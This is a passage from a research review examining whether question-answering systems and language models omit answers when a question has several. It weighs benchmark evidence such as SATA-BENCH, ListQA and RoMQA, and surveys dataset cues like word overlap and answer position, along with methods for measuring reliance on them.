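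A system may return many items of roughly the right kind without applying every condition in the question. *RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with clusters of related questions. One cluster has questions about pianists born in Paris, pianists born in Paris who play Western classical music, and classical pianists not born in Paris. Questions in the dataset have a mean of 108.6 answers and a median of 11.

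Besides the average F1, Zhong and colleagues report a robustness score, which is the lowest F1 within each cluster, averaged over clusters. If a system scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on the three questions about pianists, that cluster's score would be 0.3.

In the closed setting, a model gets 100 candidate entities and decides separately whether each is an answer. Nothing in this format favours returning just one. These are the test results:

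| System | Average F1 | Worst-in-cluster F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every candidate | 33.5 | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, no retrieved text | 35.5 | 10.2 |
| Fine-tuned model with retrieval | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuned model with gold evidence | 95.0 | 83.4 |

Zhong and colleagues interpret the drop from 63.8 to 37.9 as a lack of robustness to changes in the conditions. But a baseline that ignores the question and accepts every candidate also drops by about 21 points. It does worst on the questions with the fewest correct candidates. The robustness score therefore partly measures how much the questions in a cluster differ in difficulty, and the drop alone doesn't show that a model has misunderstood a condition.

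Most of the remaining difficulty in this setting seems to be finding evidence. However, the result with gold evidence is somewhat optimistic because the model is given only sentences that support a condition. For David Fray, a classical pianist born in Tarbes, it is given evidence that he is a pianist but nothing about his birthplace. It can then reject him as an answer to the question about Paris because one condition has no support.

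In the open setting, the model is given no candidates and writes the answers as a sequence of up to 1,024 tokens. With retrieval, its average F1 was 41.0 and its worst-in-cluster F1 was 18.4. Retrieval failures affect these scores, and so does the output limit, because a list of several hundred names won't fit.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the training data while keeping the number of questions the same. They trained one model on complete clusters and another on one question from each cluster. In the open setting, measured by the share of correct answers among the first ten, training on clusters raised the worst-in-cluster result from 1.6% to 11.7%, while the average fell slightly, from 27.0% to 26.3%. In the closed setting, worst-in-cluster F1 rose only from 28.2 to 28.6. Related training questions may therefore help a system apply conditions, at least in the open setting. Neither model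 was trained on single-answer data, so the comparison doesn't test whether such data cause omissions.

### Training only on single-answer data

Amouyal and colleagues come closer to such a test by training the separate reader on Natural Questions alone, on QAMPARI alone and on both. These are its results on the QAMPARI test set:

| Retriever | Training data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
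| BM25 | Natural Questions | 34.6 | 19.3 | 20.8 |
| BM25 | QAMPARI | 43.1 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| BM25 | Both | 47.9 | 28.2 | 30.5 |
| DPR | Natural Questions | 9.0 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| DPR | QAMPARI | 36.2 | 41.1 | 32.8 |
| DPR | Both | 34.1 | 44.8 | 32.4 |

The BM25 rows give the cleaner comparison because BM25 isn't trained and retrieves the same passages each time. Training on QAMPARI instead of Natural Questions raised F1 by about ten points. However, this reader gives at most one answer per passage in every case, and the program pools them, so a tendency to stop after one answer would hardly affect the result. The model trained on Natural Questions had higher recall than precision, the opposite of the usual pattern for count bias. Its main problem was wrong answers, perhaps because it had less training on this style of question or on rejecting irrelevant passages.

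Fusion-in-Decoder would have been a more direct test, since its output determines where the answer list ends. Amouyal and colleagues don't report a version trained only on Natural Questions, but they did add Natural Questions to its QAMPARI training data. Recall rose from 25.1% to 26.9% with BM25 and stayed at 7.8% with DPR, so adding single-answer questions didn't make this model return fewer correct answers. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the share of multi-answer training questions, but it also changed the source and total number of questions. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

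Min and colleagues tested models trained only on NQ-open against AmbigQA's full answer sets. They reasoned that one recorded answer is a sample from a distribution with several likely answers, so a model might learn the others from single-answer data. They used their probability threshold to get several answers from each model. Their own generative system, SpanSeqGen, had a set F1 of 36.4 over all questions and 24.8 on those with several answers, according to *Answering Ambiguous Questions via Iterative Prompting* (2023). On questions with several answers, it did worse than an extractive system that it had beaten in the standard setting. Min and colleagues suggest that thresholding worsened SpanSeqGen's existing trouble with long sequences, so here too the method of getting answers affects the result.

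*Answering Ambiguous Questions via Iterative Prompting* presents AmbigPrompt, a system that produces answers one at a time and uses the earlier ones to prompt for the next. Without training on AmbigQA's answer sets, it had a higher F1 on the questions with several answers than JPR, a larger system trained on those sets. This is good evidence that single-answer labels don't prevent a model from finding other answers when prompted to continue. However, AmbigPrompt also went through an extra stage of pretraining adapted to the task, which may explain part of the result. Some of the extra answers also belong to other readings of ambiguous questions.

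## Language models tested on questions with many answers

Large language models can write whole lists, but they still leave answers out when a user asks for all of them. A model may not have learned the missing answers, or it may stop before giving all the ones it could. Training on single-answer questions is only one possible cause of early stopping, and the cause is difficult to check because developers disclose little about their training data.

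### Select-all-that-apply questions

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 multiple-choice questions with at least two correct options each. The prompt lists the options, so a model has to judge them but doesn't have to recall them. It also states that more than one option is correct. Most of the questions come from datasets in which people had labelled documents by topic. For example, one question asks which topics apply to a news item about Bangladesh's tender for soft wheat. The options are wheat, barley, grain, retail, money supply and sugar, and the correct ones are wheat and grain.

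To measure count bias, Xu and colleagues subtract the number of correct options from the number a model selects. The mean difference is negative if the model selects too few options on average. They also report the mean size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and the share of questions on which the model selects the right number. These two measures capture errors that cancel out in the mean difference. For example, if two questions have three correct options each and a model selects two for the first and four for the second, its mean difference is 0 even though it selected the wrong number both times.

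| | Exact set match | Precision | Recall | Mean difference | Mean absolute difference | Right number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8 | 87.5 | 81.2 | −0.39 | 0.94 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5 | 85.5 | 85.7 | −0.04 | 0.85 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5 | 84.6 | 83.3 | −0.01 | 0.88 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9 | 89.6 | 60.6 | −1.12 | 1.48 | 22.1 |
| Crowdworkers | 17.9 | 60.6 | 54.4 | −0.60 | 1.44 | 34.1 |

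The two mean differences measure how much a model errs in each direction. Llama 3.1 70B selects too few options by an average of 1.30 per question and too many by only 0.18, a clear count bias. GPT-4.1 selects the wrong number on more than half of the questions, but it errs by about 0.4 in each direction, so it has no real tendency to select too few. The average across models is well below zero, and Xu and colleagues conclude that nearly all models select too few options. But even in this comparison, whose newest models date from April 2025, some of the strongest had almost no net count bias.

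The crowdworkers also selected too few options, although they knew that every question had at least two correct ones. They had a better sense of the number of answers than the weaker models in the table, but not the stronger ones, although Xu and colleagues make the claim about the models in general. The crowdworkers had not been trained on single-answer benchmarks, so selecting too few options can have other causes, such as doubt about what the labels cover. Someone who selects "wheat" but not "grain" may think that "wheat" makes "grain" redundant.

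As the number of correct options rises, exact match falls and the shortfall grows. Averaged over models, the shortfall is 1.71 options on the biomedical questions and 1.00 on the legal questions, both of which average more than five correct options. It is 0.09 on the news questions, which average 2.4 correct options. Reading comprehension is an exception, with a shortfall of 0.68 and an average of 2.8 correct options.

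Some of the fall in exact match would happen even without count bias, because the news questions have six options and the biomedical and legal ones have fifteen. A model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole set right 74% of the time with six options but only 46% of the time with fifteen.

### Giving a model the number of answers

Xu and colleagues separated the problem of choosing options from that of deciding how many to choose by changing the prompt. These are averages over three models:

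| Prompt | Exact set match | Precision | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.0 | 84.6 | −0.25 |
| With five worked examples | 28.4 | 76.6 | −0.42 |
| Consider each option separately | 30.5 | 86.3 | −0.64 |
| With the average number of correct options in the benchmark | 27.3 | 76.2 | −0.40 |
| With the correct number for this question | 54.0 | 83.3 | −0.08 |

Telling the models how many options were correct raised exact match by 21 points. They got 67% of the questions wrong under the standard prompt, so this removed nearly a third of the errors. Most of the errors remained, so choosing the wrong options was the larger problem for these models. A second test supports this. The researchers split each question into several, each with one correct option and all of the wrong ones. The models answered every part correctly for only 45.5% of the original questions.

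The results for giving worked examples and for considering options separately are harder to interpret. Both prompts begin by asking for "the best answer" from four candidates, although the questions have up to fifteen options and several correct answers. That wording could itself make a model select fewer options, so the test doesn't show that these approaches fail in general.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a decoding method called Choice Funnel. It works on models whose token probabilities are available:

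1. The program computes the probability of each option's letter and corrects it for the model's general preference for certain letters.
2. It selects the most probable option and removes it from the list.
3. After the first selection, it adds the option "None of the above" and repeats the process with the remaining options.
4. It stops when the model chooses "None of the above" or when the selected option has a probability above 90%. The idea behind the second rule is that probability is spread out while several correct options remain and concentrates on the last one.

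On five small models without special reasoning training, Choice Funnel had an average exact match of 23.5%, compared with 18.9% for a separate yes-or-no question about each option. It also needed about a third as many runs of the model. The effect of the stopping rules is more informative than the overall gain:

| Method | Phi-3 7B precision | Phi-3 7B recall | Phi-3 7B exact match | Llama 3.1 8B precision | Llama 3.1 8B recall | Llama 3.1 8B exact match |
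|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass with a fixed threshold | 87.3 | 35.7 | 3.0 | 80.3 | 47.4 | 13.8 |
| Funnel, 90% rule only | 65.0 | 74.8 | 3.8 | 71.9 | 52.2 | 0.9 |
| Funnel, "None of the above" only | 77.1 | 85.6 | 29.2 | 69.2 | 85.8 | 19.5 |
| Funnel, both rules | 83.3 | 70.2 | 29.3 | 78.7 | 56.2 | 19.9 |

When the models could stop only by choosing "None of the above", both found about 86% of the correct options. They could therefore recognize most of the options that the one-pass method missed, although they also selected more wrong ones. The one-pass method reads a single set of probabilities that must sum to 1, the same restriction that limits extractive models with a threshold. It never lets the models write a list, so the options it missed don't show that the models would stop too early when writing their own.

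### Lists recalled from memory

ListQA, the benchmark by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, doesn't give the model options to choose from. Its 9,045 questions have answers of three to ten items, which annotators took from Wikipedia tables. For example, one question asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for an MTV choreography award between 2010 and 2024 with him as both performer and choreographer, and the correct answer lists three songs. Other questions also require details of each item, such as the year and the result, and an item counts as correct only if its details are right too.

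Among models that answered directly, GPT-5.4 had the best F1, 36.5%, with 44.5% on plain lists and 24.9% on lists with details. Models that wrote out their reasoning first did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always does this, reached 60.7%, and reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 34.6% to 37.9%. The often-quoted ceiling of 37% therefore applies only to direct answers.

People graded every item in three models' answers to a sample of about 200 questions. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 34.6% and a recall of 37.2%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 38.5% and 38.3%. The models returned roughly the right number of items, but most of the items were wrong. These low scores don't fit the pattern typical of count bias, which is high precision and low recall.

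The results by list length support the same conclusion. The models usually scored only one to three points lower on lists of four or more items than on lists of three, and their scores were fairly stable from four items to eight. The F1 score of a system that always returned one correct item would fall from 50% on lists of three to 22% on lists of eight.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then added the source Wikipedia page to the prompt for some of the models:

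| Model | F1 from memory | F1 with the source page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 |

Giving a model the page more than doubles its score on ListQA, even though the question and format instructions stay the same. This is the best evidence that missing knowledge causes most of the errors. If a model always stopped after one or two items, it would do so with the page as well. Gemma 4 31B scored far below GPT-5.4 mini from memory but overtook it with the page, so its low score came from limited recall, not difficulty with lists. Ministral 3 3B still missed many items with the page, which suggests that very small models also have trouble extracting and organizing them.

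ListQA's prompt states that every answer has between three and ten items, so ListQA can't show how often a model would stop at one in an ordinary conversation. Even with this instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 listed only one or two items for 12.1% of the questions when answering directly.

### Two accounts of the same fact

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether models can recall two published versions of an obscure fact. Their benchmark has 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The researchers used a language model to find such disagreements among web documents that a quality filter had removed. They then ran an automated web search for independent support for each version, and people checked the results.

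These questions don't strictly have multiple answers. Mother Teresa, for example, has only one birth date. The benchmark marks an answer as incomplete if it gives only the better-supported date, even though that is a good answer. The benchmark is still useful here because it distinguishes models that recall nothing from models that recall one item but not a second.

Pan and colleagues count recall as complete if the response gives every recorded version, partial if it gives only some, and failed if it gives none or includes a wrong answer. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), had complete recall most often, on 52.4% of the questions, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50.4% and GPT-5.5 at 50.2%. All three failed on under 3% of the questions, so when their recall was not complete, they nearly always gave one version and left out the other.

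The table shows how this changes with model size for Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The last column is the share of complete responses among those that were complete or partial.

| Qwen3.5 parameters | Complete | Partial | Failed | Complete when not failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 billion | 9.7 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 12.3 | 46.3 | 41.5 | 20.9 |
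| 27 billion | 19.5 | 55.5 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| 35 billion | 21.0 | 55.9 | 23.0 | 27.3 |
| 122 billion | 28.2 | 57.2 | 14.5 | 33.1 |
| 397 billion | 32.3 | 59.2 | 8.5 | 35.3 |

Partial recall rises with model size because larger models can recall at least one version of many more facts. This doesn't mean they are more likely to omit a second answer, since the share of complete responses among those that didn't fail rose from 9% to 35%. If the models had a fixed habit of giving one answer, that share would have stayed roughly constant, so some of the smaller models' omissions are probably due to missing knowledge. But larger models may also be better at following instructions, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

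### One label at a time

In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) tested the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 on multi-label classification, where an input can have several correct labels. One task was to name all the emotions in a tweet from a list of 11, and another was to name the objects in a box after a series of moves. Each time a model was about to write a label, they recorded the probability of each possible label.

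The models usually gave nearly all the probability to one label and almost none to the others, including labels they wrote next. In 48% to 69% of cases on the tweets, depending on the model, the next label written was not the one ranked second at the first step. Ma and colleagues conclude that a language model picks labels one at a time and doesn't weigh the whole set together.

A model can show this pattern and still give a complete answer. Suppose it has learned that Canada's official languages are English and French and always writes English first. It will give a probability near 1 to "English" at the first step and to "French" at the second. Both distributions are very lopsided, but the answer is correct. The model leaves out French when it has a high probability of stopping after "English", and the recorded probabilities don't include the option to stop. They also looked much the same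 whether the model was about to continue or had reached its last label. This may be why Choice Funnel's 90% rule did so badly on its own, since it depends on the probabilities changing as the list nears its end.

Ma and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict a model's output from its internal state at the first label. For the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, the classifiers predicted the full set of labels on one emotion dataset with an F1 of 0.86, but only 0.44 for labels after the first. On the tweets, the scores were much closer, at 0.84 and 0.76. Later labels are rarer, which in itself makes them harder to predict. Still, the results fit the idea that a model's second answer often isn't determined yet when it writes the first, which would make it more likely to stop too soon.

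According to the paper's abstract, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning amplify the concentration on one label. In the main comparison, instruction-tuned and fine-tuned models have sharper distributions than base models, which have only learned to continue text. Distributions are also sharper in larger models. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

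Fine-tuning results count against the idea that single-answer training causes the sharpness. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on the multi-label tasks themselves, where many examples have several correct labels, the distributions became sharper and accuracy improved. On the dataset with the 0.86 and 0.44 results, the average F1 per example rose from 0.39 for the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model to 0.58 after fine-tuning. So a sharp distribution at each step doesn't reliably indicate that a model was trained on single answers or that its answers are incomplete.

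### Missing knowledge, early stopping and training habit

Missing knowledge is the best-supported explanation for low scores when a model answers from memory. Besides the gain from giving models the source page, every model in ListQA did better on settled historical facts than on questions tied to a range of years. Scores were also lowest on questions about Africa and Asia, which Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute to less coverage of those regions in the training data.

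Pan and colleagues found a similar link for individual answers. They counted how many documents in their web corpus supported each version of a fact. When support for the less common version was one standard deviation higher, complete recall was 15 points higher and partial recall was 15 points lower. This is a correlation, and the corpus only roughly represents what any model trained on. But the result suggests that models can miss a second answer because it is rare in ordinary text, without any influence from question-answering datasets.

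The evidence for early stopping, including the 21-point gain from giving the number of correct options, is also fairly good, but the effect is smaller and varies by model. Reasoning is another test because it can draw out answers that a model has stored but would otherwise omit. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with no reasoning or the lowest available setting. Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters gained less than 5 points, and the two smallest did slightly worse. In some cases, reasoning led a model to treat one version as the consensus and drop the other.

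The explanation that models give too few answers out of habit from single-answer training has the weakest support. Xu and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. Ma and colleagues infer it from an experiment in which they varied how many of the ten examples in the prompt had several labels. The share of such examples roughly determined the share of outputs with several labels, and they take this to mean that single-label formats dominated the models' training. But a model with balanced training might copy the pattern of its examples just as closely. The result is better evidence that a prompt can easily change how many answers a model gives.

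That also complicates the most direct comparison of models before and after further training, in which Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on ListQA. The table gives F1 and, in the last three columns, the percentage of responses that listed only one or two items.

| Model | F1, base | F1, tuned | F1, tuned with reasoning | Short lists, base | Short lists, tuned | Short lists, tuned with reasoning |
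|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 3.6 | 29.0 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.9 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 8.6 | 13.4 | 18.2 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 0.7 |

The tuned models wrote short lists more often than the base models, as one would expect if later training encouraged them to stop early. But the base models had five example lists in their prompts and the tuned models had none. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran argue that base models need examples to produce the right format and that the comparison still isolates the effect of the training stage. The second claim is hard to accept, given how strongly examples affected the number of labels Llama 3 produced.

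A model can also give a short list because it leaves out doubtful items. If a question has four correct answers and a model gives two of them, its F1 is 0.67, and adding a wrong third item lowers it to 0.57. The tuned models had higher F1 scores despite their short lists, so they may have been right to leave out some guesses.

Even if the comparison were fair, the rise in short lists could come from parts of instruction tuning other than single-answer questions, such as training to be concise or to avoid false statements. Exact-match rewards favour a single answer in theory, but these results don't isolate the reward's effect. The tendency is also not hard to override. With reasoning switched on and no further training, short lists from the tuned Qwen3.5 35B fell from 20.2% to 0.7%.

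## Other predictive cues in question-answering data and how reliance on them is measured

Having one gold answer per question is only one of the regularities a model can learn from question-answering data. Since 2017, researchers have documented several other cues and developed ways to measure how much models rely on them. Nearly all of this work uses questions with one gold answer, but a good test of single-answer training would need similar methods.

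### Word overlap

People who write a question with the paragraph in front of them tend to reuse its words. As a result, the answer is often in the sentence that most resembles the question, and a model can find that sentence by matching words without understanding much of the question or the sentence.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for reliance on such cues by adding a misleading sentence to the end of passages from the Stanford dataset. In one passage, John Elway leads the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence says that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". It shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it. A leading model of the time answered "John Elway" without the added sentence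 and "Jeff Dean" with it.

They produced these sentences in four steps:

1. A program changes the question's meaning by swapping in antonyms and similar names or numbers. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the gold answer from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
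3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, which gives up to five versions, and other crowdworkers discard any that are ungrammatical or that contradict the gold answer.

The main test runs each model on every approved version and counts only its worst answer. The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but counting the worst of several answers also penalizes ordinary slips. With one randomly chosen version, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely changed from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

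Word overlap probably explains much of this drop. The four models did better on short questions, where changing one word removes a larger share of the overlap. But Jia and Liang also added ten common words that a search program chose to confuse the model, without drawing on the question. Average F1 still fell from 75.7 to 46.1, so these models were also fragile to odd text in general. All four predate the large pretrained language models used in later work.

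Training on similar sentences is not a reliable fix. One model trained this way scored 70.4 on the original test but only 39.2 when the sentences came at the start of the passage and contained different fake answers, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence.

The test is also valid only if the added sentence doesn't give a second correct answer. Jia and Liang checked 100 added sentences by hand and found only one that someone could read as an answer. A test for omitted answers would instead add a sentence that contains another correct answer and check whether the model returns both.

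### Answer position

The first sentence of an encyclopedia paragraph often contains the most important facts, such as the date and place of a battle, which are also the obvious things to ask about. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, found that the first sentence contains the answer to 28,263 of the 87,599 Stanford training questions (32%).

Models can learn to rely on the position of the answer. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, only on examples with the answer in the first sentence, its F1 was 85.8 on test questions of the same kind and 12.1 on the rest. When they trained it on the whole dataset, the two scores were 88.7 and 88.6. The answer is in a later sentence in about two-thirds of the full training set, which seems to be enough to stop the model from relying on position. Finding a regularity in a dataset therefore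 doesn't show that models trained on the dataset use that regularity.

### Passages that give away the answer

Some passages have one person or event so prominent that a model can guess the answer without the question. Researchers check for such cues with a partial-input baseline, which is a model trained and tested with part of the input missing. If the model does well, the remaining input must contain a cue to the answer.

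Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran such baselines on five datasets. They assigned questions to passages at random to remove the information in the questions without changing the format. They replaced passages with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them to remove the information in the passages. The table gives exact match for the Stanford dataset and accuracy for three datasets that ask for a word missing from a sentence.

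| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford dataset | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| CNN (news, anonymized names) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (news, people's names) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

On Who-did-What, a model given only the passage reaches more than three-quarters of the full accuracy. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorize facts about particular people, which would explain why scores are lower on CNN, where placeholders replace the names. On the verbs, a model does slightly better without the passage than with it. That result comes from a weaker type of model than the others, so it may be partly due to the model using the passage poorly.

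Kaushik and Lipton conclude that the Stanford dataset is unusually well designed. However, partial-input baselines can detect only cues within one part of the input. Word overlap is a relation between the question and the passage, so a dataset can do well on this test and still have the problem Jia and Liang found.

The low passage-only score also has a simpler cause. Without the question, a model has to give the same answer to every question about a passage. If a passage has five questions with different answers, the model can get at most one right. The score may therefore reflect the number of questions per passage as much as the care that went into writing them.

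### Answer type and the frequency of biased examples

The question word can give away the answer when the passage contains only one phrase of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question. To find out how common such examples are, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, trained four bias models on each of five datasets as the first step of a debiasing method:

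- The question-word model sees the passage but only a word such as "when" or "where" from the question.
- The no-question model sees only the passage.
- The overlap model sees only the sentence of the passage that is most similar to the question.
- The shallow model sees everything but is a small network that can learn only simple patterns.

The table gives the percentage of examples that each bias model answers correctly. The last two columns give the percentage that at least one model gets right and the percentage that all four get right.

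| Dataset | Question word | No question | Overlap | Shallow | At least one | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford dataset | 17.9 | 8.8 | 51.9 | 32.7 | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 18.2 | 56.5 | 45.1 | 74.5 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | 29.6 | 26.8 | 41.6 | 21.3 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| NewsQA | 16.2 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 17.4 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 38.7 | 64.8 | 23.2 |

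Without the question, a model can answer 8.8% of the Stanford examples and 38.5% of the Natural Questions examples. The first figure is close to Kaushik and Lipton's 10.9%, although they used a different model. Adding just the question word raises the result by about nine points on both datasets but by less than three on TriviaQA. The increase is a rough measure of how much answer type contributes beyond the passage alone.

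The overlap column is harder to interpret. The model reads only one sentence, but choosing the most relevant sentence and reading it carefully is a reasonable way to answer many questions. One sentence is enough for 51.9% of the examples in the Stanford dataset, but that doesn't mean those questions are defective.

The cues also tend to work on the same examples. If the four models succeeded independently, all four would be right on about 3.6% of Natural Questions, but they are all right on 23.2%. Some overlap is inevitable because the models share much of their input. Still, the result suggests that Natural Questions has a large group of examples that are easy for several reasons, and a high overall score can hide poor results on the rest.

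### Wording and labels in multiple-choice options

In multiple-choice questions, the options themselves can reveal the answer. Shinoda and colleagues looked for this in ReClor, which tests logical reasoning, and *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), which contains nearly 100,000 questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Both datasets have four options per question, and earlier studies had found that models given only the options beat random guessing on both.

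To find the words responsible, Shinoda and colleagues used a statistic that compares how often options containing a word are correct with the rate expected by chance. If a word appears in *n* options and a share *p* of them are correct, then:

z = (*p* − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*)

For example, a word that appears in 400 options, 35% of which are correct, has a z of 0.10/0.0217, or 4.6. In ReClor, the highest value was 6.7. In RACE, the top words included "and" (23.6), "above" (20.7), "b" (16.5) and "c" (13.5).

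These words probably come from options such as "all of the above" and "both B and C". If so, the strongest cue in RACE arises because each question allows only one correct option, so exam writers have to combine several correct answers into one. These combined options are correct more often than chance, and a model could learn to prefer them without learning to find several answers.

Current language models can also pick up cues from the prompt. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options and one arbitrarily marked as correct, so chance accuracy is 25%. They gave 13 open-weight models five worked examples and put the correct option in the same chosen position in the examples and the test question. Some models had a median accuracy above 95% across positions, and none had a mean below 40%. When they replaced the option letters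 with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, the medians fell by 12.5 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model.

The correct answers in these prompts followed a pattern, and the models identified it correctly. The result therefore shows that models readily copy patterns from examples, much as Llama 3 copied the number of labels in its prompt. It isn't evidence that they learned during training to prefer a certain position.

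### The single answer as a cue

The table compares the single answer with the other cues. For each cue, it gives a rule that a model could learn and a case where the rule fails.

| Cue | Rule | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Answer from the sentence most like the question | Another sentence contains the answer |
| Position | Answer from the first sentence | The answer comes later |
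| Answer type | Return the date if the question begins with "when" | The passage contains two dates |
| Prominence | Return the most prominent name | The question is about someone else |
| Option wording | Choose "all of the above" | One of the options above is wrong |
| Single answer | Return one item and stop | The complete answer has two items |

Ordinary datasets contain counterexamples to the first five rules, but a single-answer dataset contains no counterexamples to the last rule. This makes the single answer a more extreme case than answer position, where BERT had tens of thousands of counterexamples to learn from.

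This cue is also harder to detect with a bias model, because a model limited to one answer would still have to find the right one. A debiasing method that looks for examples the cue solves on its own would therefore find few.

### Which cues models learn most readily

To compare cues fairly, Shinoda and colleagues trained models on examples where position, word overlap and answer type each lead to the right answer, then tested them on examples where only one of these cues does. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining.

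The models learned the position cue most easily. On both the Stanford dataset and Natural Questions, they scored highest throughout training on the examples that can be solved only by using position, and those scores rose sharply in the first few hundred steps. The models also did better on examples that can be solved with one of the other cues than on examples that can't be solved with any cue, so they had learned a mixture of cues.

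On the multiple-choice datasets, models relied more on word overlap early in training but ended up relying more on the word most strongly linked to correct options. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already be able to detect repeated words but need hundreds of training steps to learn which word predicts the correct option in a particular dataset.

They also measured ease of learning by description length, the number of bits needed to record the gold answers with the model's help. For each cue, they built a set of examples that only this cue solves. They trained a model on a small portion, used it to predict the next portion, retrained it on both, and continued until they had covered the whole set. Each gold answer costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it in advance. An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability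 of 1/8 costs three. A model that learns a cue quickly has a low total. These are the totals in thousands of bits:

| Dataset and model | Position | Word overlap | Answer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford dataset, BERT | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
| Stanford dataset, RoBERTa | 4.22 | 3.73 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions, BERT | 6.28 | 12.24 | 11.76 |
| Natural Questions, RoBERTa | 5.37 | 9.08 | 8.83 |

The sets contain 1,400 examples from the Stanford dataset and 4,000 from Natural Questions, so totals are comparable only within a dataset. On Natural Questions, position is much easier to learn than word overlap. With BERT, position requires about 1.6 bits per example, compared with 3.1 for word overlap. On the Stanford dataset, the differences are small, and RoBERTa learns word overlap more easily than position. The ranking of cues therefore depends partly on the dataset and the model.

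To explain why models prefer some cues, Shinoda and colleagues plot the loss around models that use different ones. The loss is lower and flatter around models that use the preferred cues. This fits their other results, but each plot shows only two random directions in a parameter space with over a hundred million dimensions.

They didn't test how easily a model learns to return one item and stop. By the same measure, a generative model trained on single answers should learn this very easily, because it would soon give the decision to stop a probability near 1, and that decision would then take almost no bits to encode.

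### Comparing accuracy with and without a cue

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, proposed a measure of reliance that needs no new test questions. The idea is to split an existing test set by whether a cue works and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. They call the result Prediction bias and compute it as follows:

1. A simple program assigns each question a number for the cue, such as the distance in words between the answer and the nearest word from the question.
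2. A threshold splits the questions into two groups. The program tries many thresholds and keeps the one that gives the largest result.
3. The program draws 800 questions at random from each group, computes the model's exact match, and repeats this 100 times.
4. For each group, it takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these scores as the lower and upper bounds, *L* and *U*.

Prediction bias is the gap between the two ranges, or zero if they overlap:

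Prediction bias = max(0, *L*₁ − *U*₂, *L*₂ − *U*₁)

Suppose a model answers 86% of questions correctly when the answer is within seven words of a question word and 76% when it is farther away. With samples of 800, the bounds would be roughly these:

| Group | Accuracy | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within seven words | 86.0 | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| Farther away | 76.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 |

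The Prediction bias is 83.6 − 79.0, or 4.6 points, although the accuracies differ by 10 points. The measure is conservative by design, and at these accuracies a five-point difference would give a bias of zero.

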